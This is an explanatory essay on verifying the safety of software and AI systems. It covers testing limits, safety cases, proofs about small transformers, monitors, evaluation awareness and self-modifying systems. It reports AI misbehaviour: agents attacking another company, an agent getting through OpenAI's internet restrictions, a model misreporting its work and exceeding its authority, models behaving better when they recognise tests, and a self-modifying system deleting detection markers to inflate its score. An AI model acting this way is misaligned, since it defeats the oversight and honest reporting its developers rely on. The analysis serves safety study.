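Two papers from 1993 showed that testing software long enough to establish a very low failure rate is impractical. In one of them, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software, for which engineers may want less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers 34 years, during which nobody could change the software.

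The other paper, by Bev Littlewood and Strigini, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. Suppose that before testing we regard every failure rate as equally plausible. If the system then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t ÷ (t + s).

After a million hours without a failure, the chance of getting through the next million without one is only one half. To be 99% sure of doing so, we would need 99 million failure-free hours. Better prior evidence improves these odds, but to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, that evidence would have to be so strong that the testing would hardly matter.

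Self-driving cars can make progress through testing because human drivers set a much lower standard. Human driving causes about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which at 25 miles per hour is about one death every 3.3 million hours. Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours, so its record is long enough to come close to that benchmark. But the record is nearly 300 times too short to support the target Mobileye's researchers set, which is one serious perception error in a billion hours.

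### What a safety case contributes

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence, such as simulations and tests of particular situations. Companies compile this evidence in a safety case. Waymo states that its crash record was never meant to show that its cars are safe enough. The company judges that before it releases a version, by dividing possible hazards into categories, setting criteria for each, and checking whether the evidence meets them.

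This process can address hazards too rare to appear in the record. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is relevant evidence about deaths, which the miles driven cannot yet provide. But it depends on how realistic the simulation is, and Chandler's past crashes do not include kinds that only a self-driving car would cause.

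The driving record also tests the safety case. If versions that passed the company's review keep doing well on the road, people have a reason to trust the review, even for a version that has not been driven. The rule of three applies here too, with versions in place of miles. If 30 versions in a row had passed the review and none had proved dangerous, the chance that the next one would be dangerous could still be as high as 10%. Waymo says it reviews every new version, so its review evidently did not stop the release of the August 2025 software, which drove past school buses.

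## A large language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Ordinary software then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Because the software can limit the length of prompts and responses, undecidability doesn't prevent a proof that a particular model is safe.

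The number of prompts is a more serious obstacle, because it rules out checking them one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. If a billion computers had each checked a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵. The memory of a computer that runs seL4 has far more possible contents than there are such prompts, but engineers still proved the kernel correct by finding invariants. Nobody has found anything comparable in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), because developers don't understand how its weights produce its answers. Nobody has written down exactly what such a model must never do, either.

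Even a simple "never" causes trouble. The software usually picks each token at random, and the standard formula gives a token with score zᵢ the probability

e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ),

which is always above zero. If the software may pick any token, every possible response can occur, including every harmful one. A harmful sentence of 20 tokens might have a probability of only one in a million at each step, or 10⁻¹²⁰ in all, but "the model never writes this sentence" is still false. A specification must therefore either limit the probability of harm or apply to software that discards unlikely tokens.

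### Proofs about small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved performance guarantees for transformers that they understood fairly well. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. They trained 151 single-layer models, each with about 8,300 weights, from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

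The layer gives each input number a weight and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 20, 19, 7 and 5, then 20 gets about 77% of the total weight and 19 gets nearly all the rest, so the model outputs 20. A harder input is 20, 19, 19 and 19, but 20 still gets about 53%. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position did not reduce accuracy. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this only affects inputs in which all four numbers are that small, which are about 0.01% of the total.

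A proof here combines a program, which calculates a figure b from a model's weights, with an argument that, for every model of this design, b is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof, which relied on the explanation to different degrees. The table gives averages for four of them.

| How the proof works | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
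|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify two parts of the calculation | 61.0% | 2 million |

The second proof examines only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover the input 30, 12, 7, 20, for example, it checks inputs containing 30, 20 and either 12 or 7, in the order least favorable to the model. If the model gets all of those right, it also gets the original right. This leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations to check.

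The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it doesn't analyse. Gross and colleagues call the unexplained parts "noise" and say they are the main difficulty in applying the method to larger models. Suppose a model has 100 components, each of which adds an unexplained error of up to 0.01 to a score. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and the total is around 0.1. But the proof must allow for a total of 1, because nobody has shown that the errors can't all have the same sign. If the right answer's score is 0.5 higher than the next best, the proof fails even though the model is almost always correct. The problem is worse in deeper models, since later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones. One of the cruder proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

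The result still suggests that the number of prompts need not rule out a proof. For a vocabulary of v tokens and an input of k tokens, the computation in the first proof grows roughly as vᵏ⁺¹, but in the second it grows as v³k². With 100,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, v³k² is 10²¹, which is less arithmetic than training a frontier model takes. So with the right explanation, a proof could cover 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts with a feasible amount of computation. But the explanation here was a single idea, and the models had only one job. A language model with 100 billion weights is 12 million times as large, and nobody expects one idea to explain how it writes both poems and computer programs.

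Later work has used these proofs partly for a different purpose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to grade explanations of neural networks, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. It cites follow-up studies by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

### What would count as a failure

Gross and colleagues could at least define a correct answer. Some requirements for a chatbot are just as easy to define. A company might require that its chatbot never print the password "swordfish", and one could prove that a guard that deletes the word from every output enforces this. But the chatbot could still write the password backwards, or write a nine-line poem in which the first letters of the lines spell it. The proof would still hold because it covers only the exact string, but the company wanted to stop readers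 from learning the password, and whether they learn it depends on what they can work out.

Most harms are harder to define than a leaked password. An answer explaining which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed protects most people who ask, but the same words could help someone who wants to hurt a neighbour, so no test of the text alone can separate the two cases.

David Manheim, whose blueprint for a provably safe car came up earlier, considers this the central problem. In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, he points out that engineers write a specification before they build anything. They then verify that the product meets the specification and validate that it serves its purpose. Manheim writes that most people who think about safety focus on these later checks, which he considers a mistake because the checks need something to check against. Nobody can justifiably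 call a system safe without being able to say what would make it unsafe.

One critic replied that "it bends under this load" clearly describes an unsafe metal rod, but people have only vague ideas of what would be undesirable in an AI, with many possible triggers and outcomes. The critic thought that adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, could handle such ideas more easily than a logical definition. Manheim answered that a vague description supports a vague idea of safety, which would still be an improvement. In his experience, people who call an AI system safe often mean only that nobody has convinced them it will fail. Another critic objected that a rod is just as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for rods, though it would be foolish to build with an untested one.

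I think the two sides are talking about different tasks, and each is right about one of them. An adversarial tester only has to recognise a harmful output after seeing it, and one such output is enough to show that the system can do harm. A proof of safety has to cover outputs that nobody has seen, so it needs a criterion written in advance. Vague ideas of harm are therefore enough to find faults in a language model but not to prove that it has none.

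### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Without a proof, developers can make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case consists of a claim, such as "during this training run, the model will not break into anyone else's computers", the evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two. Like a system-specific proof, it covers one system in one setting, but it gives less certainty.

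The simplest argument is that the model could not do the damage even if it tried. The evidence comes from experts who give the model good tools, help it as much as they can, and find that it still fails. This argument worked well for early language models but stops working as models improve. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI can no longer argue that its strongest models are unable to attack other companies.

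A developer can argue instead that safeguards would stop the model. The developer then has to prove things about the model's surroundings, which are simpler than the model itself. "No data from the training computers reaches the public internet" is an exact specification, and a proof of it could hold whatever the model did, just as the proof of seL4 holds for any program the kernel confines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safeguards of this kind. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, in sandboxes (restricted environments) inside virtual machines, behind a network barrier that cuts off the whole cluster. It constantly tests these safeguards by having teams of its strongest models try to get out. Such tests don't prove that the safeguards will hold, and similar restrictions have failed before. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As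 Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that in September 2026 an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

Another safeguard is a monitor that watches the model's actions and reasoning. How much it helps depends on what happens after it detects something. Suppose a monitor has a 99% chance of catching each dangerous action, independently of the others, and the model attempts 300. The chance that the monitor catches them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if the first detection stops the model, a dangerous action gets through only if the monitor misses the first one, which has a 1% chance. The calculation is optimistic, because if the model behaves the same way each time, the monitor may miss it each time.

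The third argument is that the model is trustworthy. It could do the damage and might get past the safeguards, but it won't try. If developers could establish this, the argument would cover situations with no safeguards. The evidence includes how the model behaves in tests, what its training rewarded, and what researchers can learn from its internal workings. This is currently the weakest of these arguments. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes during training because, in its words, "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

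OpenAI combines several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. But the layers may not fail independently, just as Mobileye's three perception systems may not. Every layer protects against the same model, and a model capable enough to escape from a sandbox may also be hard to monitor.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out what safety cases should contain. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because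 each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers should fix tasks that a model can pass by cheating, since rewarding a cheat teaches the model to cheat. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model could learn to produce it without changing its behavior, and monitors that read the reasoning would become less useful.

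*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, gives the most detailed account of how people would review a case. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If an urgent alert during training goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company must be ready to pause all the affected runs.

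That last rule is useful because a safety case, like a proof, no longer supports its conclusion if one of its assumptions is false. The dissenting report is also a good idea, because people who have spent months on a model have trouble seeing what is wrong with it. But the guidelines only describe how to make a safety case, without making one for any model. They also don't cover deployment, although by November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its employees, and another before public release.

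Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses money when a run stops. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, resigned and criticised the industry in an essay published in October. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks the main problem is a culture of rushing from one launch to the next and assuming people can fix problems as they appear. He wants AI companies to build in redundancy, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

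### Who checks the case

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce will spend six weeks judging whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

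Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, has the task that most resembles reviewing a safety case. A team of six will spend four months on the question of whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not produce it.
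- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's employees were using them.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, people would be able to detect the reasoning.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning, it would be much less reassuring that testers and employees had seen no sign of it. The first claim is separate evidence, because it concerns what the developers did, not how the model behaves. It isn't enough on its own, since training sometimes produces behaviour that nobody meant to reward.

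Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The four groups have less access than that. Their projects are short, they can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. thezvi also notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. They are right, but the assessors will still see training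 records and unreleased models, which no outsider could examine by sending prompts to a finished product.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want to require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. At the first level, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

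They propose to define the levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next tokens of a passage the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it has limitations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are difficult to compare between companies and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from the company's internal code. A model could also become more dangerous without getting better at predicting text, for instance if someone gave it more time to think.

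### When the model recognises the test

Most of the evidence in these safety cases comes from tests of how a model behaves. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes that evidence harder to interpret. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the problem to the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen programmed some of its engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. A model could learn to behave this way without anyone programming it to, because if training punishes misbehaviour that people notice, a model that misbehaves only when unobserved avoids punishment.

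A little algebra shows how much recognition matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of the situations that it takes to be real, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, at random, it passes n tests in a row with probability

[1 − (1 − r)p]ⁿ ≈ e^(−(1 − r)pn).

If the model passes every test, the rule of three then gives 95% confidence that p is below about 3 ÷ ((1 − r)n). With 3,000 tests, the limit is one in 1,000 if the model recognises none of them and one in 100 if it recognises 90%. If it recognises them all, no number of tests can provide evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

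Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. According to the formula, this increase would barely matter, since at 20.6% the limit after 3,000 clean tests would be about one in 800 instead of one in 1,000.

The formula assumes that recognition is random, but it probably isn't. Tests of serious misbehaviour tend to be the most contrived, because they have to present the model with an unlikely temptation. If the recognised fifth includes all of those tests, the clean record provides no evidence about serious misbehaviour. The true recognition rate may also be higher than the measured one, since researchers usually detect recognition from a model's written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there. Apollo and OpenAI also found causal evidence that the models took fewer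 covert actions, such as quietly breaking a rule, when their reasoning treated a situation as a test. So some of the good behaviour seen in tests may be a response to the testing.

A model that recognizes a test may also lead testers to overestimate the danger, because it may treat the scenario as a game and do something it would not do in real use. Overestimating the danger is usually the safer error, but a developer who dismisses every bad result as play-acting has stopped learning from the tests.

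Training a model against deception can make its deception harder to detect. Suppose developers find deceptive behaviour, change the training, and then find less of it. Cold Takes points out that the model may have become less deceptive, better at deception, or better at judging when people would catch it. It compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his drug use so well. OpenAI's guidelines therefore ask developers to track how often models recognise tests during training and, as The Indian Express reports, to set limits that would block a run. But if developers train a model until it stops mentioning tests, it could stay within those limits while still recognising them.

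It is better to make the tests harder to tell from real use, or to study real use directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists several ways to do this alongside fixed tests. The company monitors models during training and while employees use them, simulates the conditions of a release, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. Measuring the exhaust on an ordinary road would have exposed Volkswagen's cheating. Studying a language model in real use works in the same way for common failures, such as lying about finished work, but not for rare and disastrous ones, because nobody can responsibly give a model a real chance to cause a disaster to see what happens.

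Real use also exposes failures unrelated to recognition. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work on one task for a long time. When a few employees began using it, it failed in ways that none of the existing tests had covered. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The original tests had missed these failures because the testers hadn't imagined them, as with the self-driving cars that passed stopped school buses.

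### GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' findings. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority more often, by going ahead without asking permission and by turning to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

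OpenAI did not need a definition of safety to reach this decision. If a model reports that it ran a program and the log shows that it didn't, the report is false however one defines "deceptive". The company also had an earlier model for comparison, so it only had to show that the new one was worse. Evaluation awareness does little to excuse the result, because a model that misleads users when it may know it is being checked gives no reason to expect more honesty in unmonitored use.

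OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6. That is reasonable, but later versions are harder to judge because a test loses some of its value each time developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a test catches 90% of unsafe models, and a company makes ten versions that are all unsafe. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the company releases the first version that passes, the public sees only a model that passed. The usual protection is to keep some tests out of development entirely, so that nobody trains on them or uses them to pick a version, and to run them only once, on the version the company intends to release.

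## A system that is more intelligent than its examiners or rewrites itself

A language model that recognises a test weakens the evidence from it, while a less capable model of the same size might not notice the test. This difference comes from intelligence rather than complexity, and intelligence can undermine a proof's assumptions too. As with the rowhammer attack, a low average failure rate gives little reassurance when something is looking for the fault. A guard that fails once in a million attempts by a program acting at random might fail on the first attempt by a program that can predict the effects of its actions and has a goal that the guard obstructs.

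A proof about an intelligent system needs more secure assumptions than a proof about a less intelligent one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further and argues that nobody can verify a system more intelligent than people.

### From unpredictable to unverifiable

Laid out as premises, his argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence is smarter than any person.
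2. Anyone who could accurately predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it is.
3. So nobody can accurately predict all its decisions.
4. If nobody can predict what a system will do, nobody can verify that it is safe.

Therefore, nobody can verify that a superintelligence is safe.

The first three steps are a proof by contradiction that *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents as a formal result. The fourth appears in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016), which quotes Gerwin Klein, who led the proof of the seL4 kernel, as saying that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe".

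The second premise is true only if the person has to predict unaided and in time. Somebody with a copy of the program and enough paper could work out each decision by following the instructions, without becoming any smarter. In practice, people can't predict such systems move by move. The developers of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, and of AlphaZero, which plays Go at a superhuman level, didn't know what their programs would play next.

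The fourth premise is the weak one. Let f(s) be the action the system takes in situation s. Predicting the system requires knowing f(s) for every s, but proving a bound on it requires showing only that f(s) always belongs to some set A of acceptable actions. If a guard replaces every action outside A with a default inside it, the bound holds whatever f is. This is why a chess engine's makers can prove that it plays only legal moves. Klein's own kernel is another counterexample, since its proof covers every program the kernel confines, including ones nobody can predict.

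Yampolskiy himself says people can predict some things about smarter agents. Deep Blue's makers expected it to win, and it did. He also cites an idea named after the writer Vernor Vinge, that as a program becomes more intelligent, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. The laws of nature also limit every agent, so even a superintelligence shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

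Unpredictability does make it harder to choose A. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, point out that a smarter agent may know facts we don't and win in ways we would not have recognised as winning. A tenth-century jailer who tried to list every way to send a message out of a prison would have left out radio. It is safer to list what the system may do than what it may not, as with the five advisories of the aircraft networks. But people want a superintelligence to do more than choose among five advisories, and every addition to A may contain something they failed to foresee.

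Yampolskiy's 2016 paper also makes an argument that doesn't depend on prediction. Someone has to check every proof, someone else has to check the checker, and the chain usually ends with a human whose mind nobody can verify. More checking raises our confidence, but never to 100%. Since an AI can serve as a checker, he concludes that AI is unverifiable as well.

The endless chain of checkers does rule out certainty, but this applies equally to the proof about an automatic door. Yet Yampolskiy (2022) states in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that people can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code, and calls such a program safe in every sense. If the chain doesn't prevent people from verifying that program, it can't be what makes a superintelligence unverifiable.

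The 2022 paper focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would also work for easier ones. But proof that the worst case can't be controlled would not rule out controlling a less capable system, or one that can't rewrite itself.

An earlier version, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), describes the paradox of ordering an AI to "Disobey!" The AI violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. No machine can therefore follow every order, but a machine that ignores this one harms nobody. The paper also cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of it, and infers that people can't control a system too intelligent for them to model. That may be true of steering the system precisely, but some safeguards work without such a model. For example, a fuse protects a house from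 overload without a model of the appliances in it.

### A question that a truthful system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a more precise limit. They consider a system A that receives a program and answers that it always halts, that it doesn't, or "don't know". They define three properties:

- A is safe if it never gives a false answer.
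- People trust A if they assume that it is safe.
- A is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, whenever a person can provably solve a problem, A has at least some chance of solving it.

They prove that no system has all three. The simplest version of the proof supposes that A always finishes and gives the same answer every time, and uses this program:

```
Puzzle:
    if A(Puzzle) = "halts", loop forever
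    otherwise, stop
```

If A answers "halts", the program loops forever and the answer is false. A never gives a false answer, so it doesn't answer "halts", and the program therefore halts. The answer "doesn't halt" would then be false too, so A must answer "don't know". Anybody who knows that A never gives a false answer can work out that the program halts, so people can solve a problem that A can't.

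The full proof also covers systems that answer partly at random or sometimes never finish. For these systems, the program receives a record of A's run and checks each step, which always takes a finite time.

People have no special insight here, because the puzzle is about A and not about them. We could write a similar program that asks a person, Alice, whether it will halt, and then loops forever if she answers "yes". Alice can't truthfully say that it halts, but A can if it knows that she never gives a false answer. A can also prove that "if A never gives a false answer, Puzzle halts". People can conclude that Puzzle halts only because the theorem lets them assume that A never gives a false answer. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

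The result depends largely on its definitions. A system could solve every problem that anyone has ever faced and still not count as an AGI because it fails one puzzle about itself. Its developers could train a new version to solve that puzzle, but the new version would have a puzzle of its own. A system that never gives a false answer may also be unsafe in the ordinary sense, since it might truthfully explain how to make a poison. The revised version for FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing, uses more modest terms. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning".

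The result also holds for some decidable questions. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a program that asks A whether the program itself will halt within T steps, stops if A answers "no", and otherwise runs forever. A "yes" would be false, and so would a "no" given early enough for the program to stop within T steps. A must therefore run for almost T steps or abstain. If T is a million billion, that takes about 12 days at a billion steps a second, but a person who trusts A can work out in a few lines that the program doesn't halt in time.

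The revised paper extends the theorem to harm. Suppose that a program does harm if A calls it harmless, and stops otherwise. An accurate A has to abstain, although the program is in fact harmless. A gatekeeper that refuses everything A can't clear would refuse this program, but nothing of value would be lost. The theorem therefore restates, for a single system, that every sound verifier sometimes has to refuse something safe. It gives no reason to think that people can't prove A accurate.

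### Whether safety survives the next change

If a system rewrites itself, a proof that one version is safe may not apply to the next. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can in principle certify a fixed, finite system. But he claims that no algorithm can tell in general whether a certified system will still be safe after its next change, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a permanent certificate.

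He represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). He proves that if Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to that property.

The theorem is correct, but his conclusion about certified systems doesn't follow from it, as his own example shows. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that never answers any input except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so if we know that the current version is safe, we can easily answer the question he calls undecidable by saying that its safety won't survive. The set in the theorem is undecidable only because we can't always tell whether the current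 version is safe, but his conclusion is about systems we already know are safe.

A different example proves the general claim. Suppose the current version of a system prints the text of some program T and an input I, then stops, and its next version is HaltHarm, the two-line program that runs T on I and then harms humans. Every such current version is harmless, but the next one is harmless only if T never halts on I. An algorithm that could predict whether a safe system stays safe after a rewrite would therefore solve the halting problem.

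But nobody has to let a system change by such a rule. A system could instead replace itself only when it has a proof that the new version is safe and follows this same replacement rule. If the first version is safe and the proofs are sound, every later version is safe by induction. The system can therefore keep changing forever and still have a permanent certificate.

Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, and that a system required to supply proofs will have to give up safe changes whose proofs are too long. He also warns that a new version may start acting before anyone has finished checking it. That is a risk for a company in a hurry, but the company can keep the old version in service until the check is complete.

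He makes two other attempts to rule out exceptions. One uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. So there is no general method for certifying that a property holds on all possible finite hardware. But developers need a proof only for the hardware they use, and an invariant can sometimes extend the proof to other hardware.

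Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor weaker than the system sees only part of its behaviour, so the system can misbehave unseen. A supervisor strong enough to see everything would itself be an AGI and need another supervisor. But the weak supervisor in his proof looks only at a limited set of outputs. A supervisor that reads the program can prove facts about all the program's outputs, as Reluplex does by reading a neural network's weights. A supervisor that checks proofs can also be much simpler than the system that finds them.

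### Gödel machines and Löb's theorem

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a system that accepts only proven changes to its own code. It starts with a program for solving problems, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, its code, its surroundings and its goal. It rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code now would serve its goal better than continuing to search. This proof covers only usefulness, so a safe version would also have to prove that the new code meets a safety specification.

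According to a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, such a machine must approve another agent's design without knowing exactly what that agent will do, as Vinge's principle describes. Suppose the machine reasons in a mathematical theory T and considers a successor that also uses T. It knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the machine needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe" for every action the successor might consider.

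Löb's theorem prevents T from proving that principle in general. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", T already proves φ. We can derive this from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

- Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
- Add the assumption "φ is false" to T. The enlarged theory then proves that T doesn't prove φ.
- T fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency.
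- By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that.
- The assumption that φ is false therefore leads to a contradiction in T, so T proves φ.

Let φ be "this action is safe". If T proved the principle for every action, T would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. So a sound theory can't supply the general trust the machine needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. *On Controllability of AI* quotes a warning that the obstacle "may make it impossible" for an AI to prove safety properties about its next generation.

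One way around the obstacle is to let each successor use a weaker theory. We can form a theory T₁ by adding to T the axiom that whatever T proves about safety is true. Adding the same kind of axiom about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. A machine that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but each change lowers the theory by one level. After ten changes the machine uses T and can't approve another successor this way.

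Designers can also keep the proof checker out of the machine's reach. The machine can then rewrite everything else, including its planner and its search for proofs, but only with changes that the checker accepts. The machine doesn't have to prove that the checker's theory is sound. People assume that it is, as they do with the mathematics behind any other proof they accept. The guarantee depends on that assumption and on hardware that protects the checker.

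Some specifications avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. For example, if the hardware can't carry a motor command above a certain limit, the system can't exceed that limit however it rewrites its software. The theorem matters when a successor's actions are acceptable only because the successor has found a proof that they are.

### Benchmark tests in place of proofs

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine for practical work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explained in 2025 that the main reason is that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to such a system are improvements. The system they introduced, the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses a language model to write software, including its own code. To prove that a better file-editing tool would help it, for example, one would need a theory of how the language model will behave and a theory of which programming tasks people will set,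 and neither exists.

The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests each change. It keeps an archive of versions, picks one, has it modify its own code, and runs the result on a benchmark of programming tasks. Versions that still work join the archive, so a change that looks useless at first can lead to a better version later. The machine's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Only the program around the underlying language model changed.

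The experiment also produced an example of cheating. The researchers wanted to stop the system from claiming to have used tools it hadn't used, and they detected false claims by looking for special markers in its records. One version got a high score by removing the markers, so someone who looked only at the score would have recorded a success.

Repeated self-modification weakens the assurance from tests more than the assurance from proofs, because the tests' chances of error accumulate. Gumbau Mezquita describes a scheme, similar to current industry practice, in which developers certify a version with 99.9% confidence, allow one change and certify again. If each certificate has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 certificates in a row are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. By contrast, 1,000 sound proofs that rest on the same assumptions are all correct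 if those assumptions are true.

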